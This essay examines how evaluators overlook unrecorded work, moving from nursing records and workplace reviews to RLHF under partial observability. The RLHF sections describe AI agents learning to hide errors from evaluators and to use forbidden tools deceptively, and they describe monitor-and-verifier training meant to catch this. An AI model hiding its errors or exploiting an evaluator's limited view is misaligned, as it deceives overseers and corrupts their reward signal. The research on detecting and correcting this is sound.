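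A low time for a task can reflect skill, work left undone or work left out of the record. In a study of 200 patients moved between hospital units, nurses took 9 to 12 minutes on average for a transfer, while NIC allows 16 to 30. But 46 percent of staff left out part of the handover of clinical information or documents, and staff neglected patients' care needs in up to 39 percent of cases. The researchers also believed that nurses had left other tasks unrecorded, which would have raised the workload by up to 29 percent.

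Some common tasks still had no code. When researchers observed one hospital ward remotely, the activity they saw most often was registering prescriptions. It made up about a third of the indirect care they observed, but NIC had no category for it. The researchers found this gap because they watched the nurses instead of counting codes.

### The time it takes to write things down

The objection that records take time away from the work is at least a century old. A writer joked in 1917 that whenever nurses discussed record-keeping at a convention, one would ask whether she should neglect her patients to write about them. In a more recent study that Rodríguez-Suárez and colleagues cite, community nurses spent an average of 8 hours a week on clinical documentation and another 3.6 hours on organisational documentation. Nurses who did more organisational documentation were more likely to feel overworked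 (a correlation of 0.38), while the correlation for clinical documentation was weak and could have been due to chance. Nurses may mind paperwork less when it helps them care for a patient.

NIC has a code for documentation. In a study of cancer surgery, nurses used it for nearly 19 percent of the interventions they recorded, more than twice as often as any form of direct care. This figure reflects how often they used the code, not how much time they spent on documentation.

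Much of the resulting record may go unread. *The Integration of AI into the Nursing Process* (2025) surveyed 54 nursing professionals about NIC and two related classifications. About half found the systems too time-consuming, and the same share found the standard diagnoses useful for reasoning and planning. Only 16.7 percent used the classifications in handovers or daily care. An older survey that Ellingsen and colleagues cite found that nurses referred to care plans in 1 percent of handovers.

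Recording informal help can take longer than giving it. Suppose the on-call engineer gives ten one-minute warnings a month and needs six minutes to write up each one so that a reviewer would understand it. She would spend an hour documenting ten minutes of advice. She can't record only the warnings that matter, because she learns which ones those are much later, if at all. If the service would have gained more from an hour of her attention than from a fuller record, writing up the warnings is overjustification.

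### What people gain from being unseen

Suppose the payment company avoided this burden by automatically recording every screen, keystroke and conversation. The recordings would include the corridor warning, but a reviewer would still have to find it, understand it and estimate the damage it prevented. Colleagues who knew they were being recorded might also be less willing to admit a mistake, or might offer advice mainly to have it on record.

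The anthropologist Lucy Suchman examined the risks of such records in a 1995 article. According to AcaWiki's summary, *Making work visible*, she saw a contradiction in studying work. Describing what people do can help others support it, but every description leaves things out, and those omissions can lead to decisions that make the work harder. She compared these descriptions to maps, which people draw for a purpose and which show some features at the expense of others.

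People still have to interpret the extra footage. Suchman noted that people who watched video of others at work sometimes misread it, favouring the designers' idea of how to use a machine over what made sense to the worker. People further from the work are more likely to make such mistakes. At one law firm, the lawyers had a simplified picture of a complex task that their own paralegals did. Nardi writes that a physician called Diana Forsythe a "walking tape recorder" because he saw her taking notes but not the analysis she did as she wrote.

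Records that people keep to cooperate can also be used to judge them. In Suchman's example, airline ground staff tracked planes to coordinate with each other, while managers used the same information to hold the staff to account. The staff had some leeway to reconcile the official schedule with what was actually happening, and closer tracking could take that leeway away. In the late 1990s, Star and Strauss expected monitoring to reach senior workers too, and warned that smart badges and emotion-sensing software might let employers measure even highly creative work.

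Working unseen gives people privacy and some control over their day. Nardi summarises work by Libby Bishop, who found that companies often disrupted informal communication when they tried to rationalise every task. Small evasions let people spare each other's feelings, rearrange a schedule or slip out when they need to. These adjustments become difficult when everything is explicit, and people feel more strain. In one office that Bishop helped to redesign, workers gave up some of their own floor space so that a new colleague could have a permanent desk. Nardi interprets this as an effort to protect their informal contact.

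The case for recording is strongest when somebody is about to reorganise the work, because planners set aside no time or staff for tasks they don't know exist. Kristina Westerberg, whose research Nardi also describes, found that home care managers in Sweden relied on informal networks to solve problems that the official hierarchy could not. A planned computer system supported only the hierarchy, and nobody discussed whether it could also support the networks. But the networks were valuable partly because managers could form and re-form them as needed, and a detailed official record might have discouraged that.

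Sometimes it is enough to record that work took place without recording its content. A hospital can note that a nurse spent an hour with a dying patient's family and keep no account of what they said. This protects the time from being cut and keeps the conversation private, but it doesn't show how well the nurse handled it.

### Work that people choose to hide

Asking for fuller records also fails when people expect the truth to count against them. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students who also worked as researchers at an American university. All but one used language models. Fifteen were selective about whom they told, 17 mentioned stigma, and 16 said their institution had no policy on such tools. One student would happily tell friends in a bar that an AI was helping with a translation, but told few people at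 work that it had helped with computer scripts.

A supervisor who reads the finished paper in such a case sees neither the model's drafting nor the student's effort to keep the model's mistakes out. Not knowing about the drafting may lead the supervisor to overrate the student's writing. Thirty-one of the students checked the model's answers against other sources, and many limited which tasks they would give it. If the supervisor learned only that the student had used AI, they could underrate the student's contribution. One student feared that colleagues would then think "it's not really your idea".

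The interviews show what students expected from disclosure, but not how supervisors would have judged the same paper with and without it. The students were also volunteers at one university, interviewed in mid-2025, and norms have been changing quickly. Still, the interviews give a reason to distrust usage logs as a measure of approval. Many of these students kept using tools they distrusted, because they were short of time or thought everyone else used them, whereas common theories of technology treat continued use as a sign of satisfaction. Nine of the 15 non-native English speakers said the tools helped them compete in a system that favours English.

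Clear rules may make honesty safer, but they can also increase fear. One student said new lab guidelines had produced "fear or stigma" but had also made it easier to limit the student's own use of AI. Another student described their use of ChatGPT in the methods section of a paper and included screenshots. The student said that a few professors objected and that one examiner, who rejected any use of AI, lost their place on the examining board. The student successfully defended the paper and was helping to set up a committee to write a disclosure policy.

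### Adding facts by contesting a score

The student with the screenshots could answer the professors because they had stated their objection. Letting people respond to an assessment can also reveal work that no log contains. Suppose the payment company shows the engineer a draft assessment that describes her week as quiet, along with a list of the records it was based on. She sees that the reviewer read only the incident tracker and the history of code changes. She describes the corridor conversation, and her colleague confirms it. The reviewer can then credit the warning even though no one recorded the conversation.

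For this to work, the company has to show her more than a number. If she saw only a score of six out of ten, she would not know whether the reviewer had missed the warning or had known about it and thought it unimportant. More evidence helps with the first problem, but the second requires an argument about how important the warning was. Someone with the power to change the score also has to consider her reply. Suchman, in the abstract of a 2016 reprint of her article, treats every representation of work as an interpretation, whether it comes from the workers or from outside designers. The engineer's account is therefore open to question too, which is why her colleague's confirmation matters.

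Appeals also correct mistakes unevenly. Suppose ten engineers each deserve a score of 10, but the reviewer gives five of them 8 and the other five 12, so the average is correct. If the five underrated engineers appeal and win, they get 10, while the overrated ones have no reason to complain and keep their 12. The average rises to 11, and the engineers who appealed still rank below colleagues who did no better. An engineer who never learned that her advice had prevented an outage would not know she had grounds to appeal.

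Access to the software company matters as well. After one of the Norwegian researchers presented findings about the hospital's software to managers at another hospital, the company feared losing a large contract. Ten of its senior managers met him and spent two hours disputing his account. The nurses, who had complaints about the company's care plans, had no direct way to reach it and hoped the researchers would pass their concerns on.

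## Can an evaluator correct for what it cannot see?

Appeals work only if people know what the evaluator missed and are willing to speak up. An evaluator might instead estimate the missing work from the records. Suppose staff at the payment company write up a quarter of their mentoring sessions. If the logs show five sessions, about twenty probably took place.

Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, traces it to work by Horvitz and Thompson in 1952. The evaluator divides the value of each recorded item by the chance that someone records such an item, then adds up the results:

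estimated total = sum over recorded items of (value / chance of a record)

The estimate is only approximate because the number of sessions logged varies by chance. If twenty sessions took place, the estimate would typically be off by about eight.

The evaluator has to learn the one-in-four rate from a source outside the log, such as work diaries, because five recorded sessions could be a quarter of twenty or half of ten. The recorded sessions must also resemble the unrecorded ones. Statisticians call data "missing at random" when the chance that an item is missing depends only on facts they can observe. For example, remote staff who mentor by chat might record 80 percent of their sessions and office staff 10 percent. The evaluator can correct for that difference by weighting the two groups separately.

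The estimate will be too high if people are more likely to record sessions that went well. Suppose ten of the twenty sessions saved four hours each and the other ten saved nothing, and staff recorded 40 percent of the useful ones and 10 percent of the useless ones. The overall recording rate is still a quarter, but the log will contain about four useful sessions and one useless one. Multiplying the 16 logged hours by four gives 64 hours saved, when the true figure is 40.

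Corridor warnings break another assumption, stated in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (2017), that no case is certain to be missing. If nobody ever records a corridor warning, the logs show zero whether there were none last year or two hundred, and multiplying zero by any weight still gives zero. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) notes that most surveys include a small fraction of "hardcore nonrespondents", whose chance of responding is effectively zero. In a workplace, an entire kind of work may have no chance of being recorded, so the error can be much larger.

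Even when the assumptions hold, weighting is better at estimating totals than at crediting individuals. An engineer who held four sessions has a 32 percent chance of getting no credit because none of them is in the log. A colleague with one recorded session would get credit for four. The department's total would still be right on average.

### What unlimited feedback leaves open

Developers of AI systems can also try to correct the evaluator's judgments. Lang and colleagues asked whether developers could infer the true value of what happened from an evaluator's choices if they knew exactly what the evaluator believed after reading each record. They answer this in Theorem 5.2 for an evaluator who makes unlimited comparisons and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula.

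The theorem uses two tables of numbers. Table B has a row for each record and a column for each possible episode, and each entry is the probability the evaluator assigns to that episode after reading that record. Multiplying B by the true returns, G, gives the return the evaluator expects for each record. Table Γ adds up the values of the states in each episode to give that episode's return.

- **ker B**, the kernel of B, contains every change to the episodes' returns that leaves the value of every record the same. If the evaluator thinks two episodes are equally likely to lie behind a record, adding 3 to the return of one and subtracting 3 from the other is such a change.
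- **im Γ**, the image of Γ, contains every set of returns that someone could produce by giving each state a value and adding up.

A change that belongs to both is one that the evaluator's choices can't reveal and that a consistent set of values could produce. Lang and colleagues call the collection of these changes, ker B ∩ im Γ, the ambiguity. They prove that another set of returns, G̃, leads to exactly the same choices as the true returns if and only if

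G̃ = G + G′ + c

where G′ belongs to the ambiguity and c is a constant, which affects no decision. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the evaluator's choices determine everything that matters. Otherwise, no amount of further feedback of the same kind will identify the true returns.

In the NumPy example, the ambiguity contains only zero. The one unclear record is the silent log, which could mean a quiet success or a decision to stop after installing Python. But the evaluator also compares clear logs, including one from an agent that tries to install NumPy without Python and visibly fails, and one from an agent that does nothing. Comparing these two shows that a failure lowers the value by 1. If Python's own value is left out, installing Python and then visibly failing has a value of −1. Adding back the 1 lost to the failure gives 0, the value of stopping after Python.

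The developers can now solve for the value of a quiet success, x. The doubting evaluator values silence at 0.5 and gives a quiet success a 10 percent chance:

0.5 = 0.1 × x + 0.9 × 0, so x = 5

The trusting evaluator values silence at 4.5 and gives a quiet success a 90 percent chance, which also gives x = 5. The two evaluators disagree about the same log, but the developers can infer the same values from their choices by allowing for what each believes. The calculation assumes that a failed install is equally bad with or without Python. The evaluator must also give a quiet success some chance, because otherwise x would drop out of the equation, much as corridor warnings drop out of a weighted total.

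The CUDA example is different because a successful install leaves the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors. This doesn't harm the evaluator, since both successes are worth 10, but the developers can infer only the average of the two values from the evaluator's choices. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, values of 11 for a success with errors hidden and 9 for one with errors shown fit the feedback as well as 10 and 10.

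That small change is enough to mislead the agent. When half of all attempts succeed, hiding errors is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2.5 under the mistaken values, and showing them is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2. Under the true values, hiding errors is worth 2 and showing them is worth 2.5, so the agent should show its errors. The developers could assume that hiding errors adds nothing to a success, but this would be their own judgment about values, which the evaluator's choices neither support nor contradict.

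### Training that allows for the evaluator's view

Lang and colleagues tested the correction in the four settings where standard RLHF had chosen the wrong action. When they gave the training procedure the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs, it found the best action in three of the four. In both NumPy settings, the agent installed quietly. In the CUDA setting where only one attempt in ten would succeed, it correctly stopped after installing the drivers. They attribute this result to luck because the theory leaves the values ambiguous there. In the other CUDA setting, the agent still hid its errors.

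The correction changes what the agent learns but not the evaluator's opinion. When the CUDA agent correctly stopped, the evaluator still undervalued it by 5.4. This doesn't affect an agent trained on the corrected reward, but an employee whose manager held the same mistaken belief would get a poor review.

The developers also have to know the evaluator's beliefs fairly accurately. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But small errors can still change a decision. If the doubting evaluator gives a quiet success a 10 percent chance and the developers assume 20 percent, they will infer that the success is worth 2.5 instead of 5. The agent then learns to log verbosely, just as it did without the correction. Any assumed chance above 12.5 percent has this effect. By contrast, any assumption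 about the trusting evaluator's beliefs leads to the right choice in this example. The correction is most fragile for the evaluator who most undervalues the work, because that evaluator's choices depend so little on what the work is worth.

More feedback does not correct a wrong assumption. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) studied the reverse situation, in which the learning system has the partial view and must infer the hidden state using an imperfect model. They derived a limit on the error in the learned reward. One part of that limit shrinks as people make more comparisons, but another depends on how accurate the model of the hidden state is and does not shrink with more comparisons. Lang and colleagues also give an example in which some values that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse behavior than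 training with no correction.

### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré replaced beliefs about whole episodes with impressions of their features. They found that for feedback to be enough in this version, every combination of features that can occur must be obtainable by adding and subtracting the evaluator's impressions. In practice, the evaluator has to notice each important feature at least some of the time.

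In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator scores blocks of code by four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator misses a vulnerability in one block. The scores would be the same however much the evaluator disliked vulnerabilities, so they are compatible even with a reward that favours vulnerabilities. Lang and Forré then add a block in which the evaluator does notice a vulnerability. If this block scores −4, the one with the missed vulnerability scores 1, and the evaluator sees no other difference between them, a vulnerability must be worth −5. The developers can then correct the mistaken score from 1 to −4.

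The same reasoning could apply to good work. If a reviewer has read and credited some warnings, a system could learn how much the reviewer values a warning and apply that to warnings the reviewer missed. But it would need another way to detect those warnings. Lang and Forré assume that the learned reward can be computed from the whole episode, and they acknowledge that this may be unrealistic in complex environments. The assumption is reasonable when developers store every command an AI agent types and the evaluator sees only a summary, but it fails for an unrecorded conversation in a corridor.

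Nobody has a list of the features a person cares about, so Lang and Forré propose using a large AI model's internal representations instead. The simplest version applies when the evaluator lacks information rather than skill. Developers would train the reward model only on what the evaluator saw, then give it full episodes when it scores the agent. Standard RLHF instead attaches the evaluator's scores to events the evaluator never saw.

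An evaluator who sees everything but misunderstands some of it is harder to imitate. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version, in the hope that it will overlook what the evaluator overlooks. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal and have not tested it.

### A monitor that reads the whole interaction

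Li and colleagues object that methods based on beliefs need someone to specify those beliefs by hand, which is impractical for open-ended tasks. Their alternative makes training a game between two AI models. After the agent finishes a task, a monitor reads the full interaction and either accuses the agent of deception or reports that it found none. An accusation has to quote the behavior and the evidence. A third model, the verifier, rewards the monitor for valid accusations, penalises it for invalid ones, and sets the penalty for the agent:

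agent's reward = reward from the evaluator's partial view − λ × verified deception

The number λ controls how heavily deception counts. The monitor trains faster than the agent to keep up with the agent's new tricks. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this training produces an honest agent even if the verifier makes some mistakes.

The method worked well on the three small models whose behavior ordinary reinforcement learning had made worse. The agents almost stopped using forbidden tools when searching and shopping, and deception in role-playing fell below 10 percent. The agents also answered more search questions correctly without the forbidden tool than they had before any training. A monitor that did not learn during training was much less reliable. In one case, the agent still used the forbidden tool for 97 percent of questions.

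A simple program that checked whether the monitor's quotations appeared in the interaction was essential. Without this check, the verifier accepted about half of the monitor's invalid claims, and the agent went back to the forbidden tool almost every time. False accusations probably removed the advantage of behaving honestly, because an honest agent could be penalised too.

The game corrects overrating by cutting the agent's reward for verified deception, but it gives no extra credit for good work that the evaluator missed, such as a careful check that had no effect on the visible result. A second monitor, rewarded for finding uncredited good work, might address that, but Li and colleagues did not test one. Either monitor could find only what the interaction log contains.

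### Inspecting a random sample in full

If the records lack the necessary information, the evaluator has to gather more evidence. It can judge work after the outcome is known or keep wider records, but both add effort to every piece of work. Inspecting a random sample thoroughly takes less effort.

Suppose the payment company picks one week in ten for each engineer and interviews the engineer and close colleagues about everything the engineer did that week. Every corridor warning now has a 10 percent chance of entering the evidence, so weighting works again. If the interviews uncover 12 warnings in a year, the engineers probably gave about 120. The company must pick the weeks at random, because if it looked only at weeks with outages, it would mostly miss the weeks when a warning had worked.

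The company can combine the interviews with cheap scores from an AI judge that reads the logs of every week. Kim's method, in its simplest form, is

corrected average = AI's average for all weeks + average of (inspector's score − AI's score) for the inspected weeks

Suppose the AI's scores average 6.0 across all 500 weeks. If inspectors check 50 of those weeks and give an average of 7.1 where the AI gave 5.9, the corrected average for all 500 is 6.0 + 1.2 = 7.2. This works even if the AI's scores are biased, because the sample shows how far off they are on average.

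The company doesn't need to know why the AI errs, either. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) illustrates this with an invented student who compares an AI system's usual feedback with a plainer, shorter version. The student's AI judge favours long answers and finds no real difference between the two versions over 60 items. The student then grades 15 random items from each version by hand, without knowing which version produced them, and uses the grades to correct the comparison. The correction works even if the student never notices the bias towards length, provided the sample is random and the hand grading is good.

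The number of inspections the AI saves depends on R², the share of the variation in the inspectors' scores that the AI's scores can predict. With an R² of 0.7, Kim calculates that 2,000 AI scores and 65 expert scores give as precise an average as 200 expert scores alone. If R² is only 0.1, the same formula gives 182 expert scores instead of 65. An AI that reads only the logs will predict unrecorded contributions poorly, so it saves fewer inspections when the records are less complete.

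A company should therefore inspect more of the work that leaves poor records. In one of Kim's examples, an evaluator has 500 items of each of two types, with an R² of 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other. The cheapest adequate design inspects 33 of the better-predicted items and 61 of the others.

Kim assumes that the expert's score is correct, which is optimistic for unrecorded work. People forget conversations, and an interview that uncovers a warning doesn't show whether there would have been an outage without it. Random inspection is also a poor basis for one person's pay. If an engineer gives one valuable warning in a year, there is a 90 percent chance that it falls outside the inspected weeks. If it falls inside one, weighting gives her ten times the credit. These errors cancel over many people or many training episodes, so rewards that are noisy but correct on average are better suited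 to training an AI agent, which may go through thousands of episodes, than to setting an annual bonus.

Lang and colleagues suggest mixing expensive judgments of full episodes with cheap judgments of partial ones, and cite research on how to divide the budget. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) trained a language model to answer yes-or-no versions of reading and science questions. They assumed that a correct label cost $1 and a label from a small, error-prone model cost 10 cents, and trained on the cheap labels first, then the correct ones.

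The best mixture of cheap and good labels depended on the budget. With $64 or less, buying only cheap labels worked best, because a few dozen good ones were too few to teach the model the task. Between about $256 and $512, many cheap labels followed by some good ones gave the highest accuracy. From about $1,000, buying only good labels worked best.

These thresholds probably don't carry over to unrecorded work. The small model's labels were useful because it could read the whole question and was right more often than chance. If the log looks the same after an unrecorded success as after no attempt, an evaluator who sees only the log will label both the same way, and even a thousand such labels won't help tell them apart. Extra cheap labels would still help with the visible parts of the task, leaving more of the full inspections for the rest.

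### Removing a contributor

An evaluator can estimate the value of a person or an AI agent without finding any trace of what they did, by comparing results with and without them. Researchers who train teams of AI agents call this comparison a difference reward:

difference reward = team's result − team's result without this member

Suppose one AI agent writes configuration files and another checks them, sending warnings in messages that nobody stores. A working file is worth 100 and a failing one is worth 0. The writer's files work 40 percent of the time without the checker and always work with it, so the writer alone produces an average of 40 per file and the pair produces 100. The checker alone produces nothing.

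Removing the checker lowers the result by 60, and removing the writer lowers it by 100. These two difference rewards add up to 160, more than the team produced, because the checker's 60 also depends on the writer. The excess doesn't matter for training, because an agent's behavior doesn't affect what the team would have achieved without it, so the agent can raise its difference reward only by raising the team's result. But the rewards can't be used as shares of a fixed bonus.

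The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the total in 1953. Imagine the members joining the team one at a time, credit each with the increase when they join, and average over every possible order. If the checker joins first, it adds 0 and the writer then adds 100. If the writer joins first, it adds 40 and the checker adds 60. The averages are their Shapley values:

| | Writer | Checker | Sum |
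|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| Shapley value | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The methods also differ when members can replace each other. If a second checker would catch the same errors, removing either one changes nothing, so each gets a difference reward of zero, though removing both would lower the total by 60. The checkers' Shapley values are 10 each, and the writer's is 80.

Shapley values require the result for every possible combination of members. Two agents have four combinations, ten have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million, so in practice researchers estimate the values from a random sample of joining orders. Rerunning a task without one agent may take only computing time in a simulation, but a company that removes its on-call engineer to measure her contribution risks a real outage.

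The comparison is also slow when the benefits are rare. If an engineer's warnings reduce the chance of an outage from 2 percent a week to 1 percent, the company would need about 2,300 weeks with her and as many without, more than 40 years of each, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Colleagues would also adapt to her absence, perhaps by checking their own files more carefully, so the comparison would partly measure how well they coped.

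A short trial can even make a useful contribution look harmful. In the capability trap, cutting maintenance raises output at first, so a company that removed its maintenance crew for one month and compared output would conclude that the crew had been reducing it.
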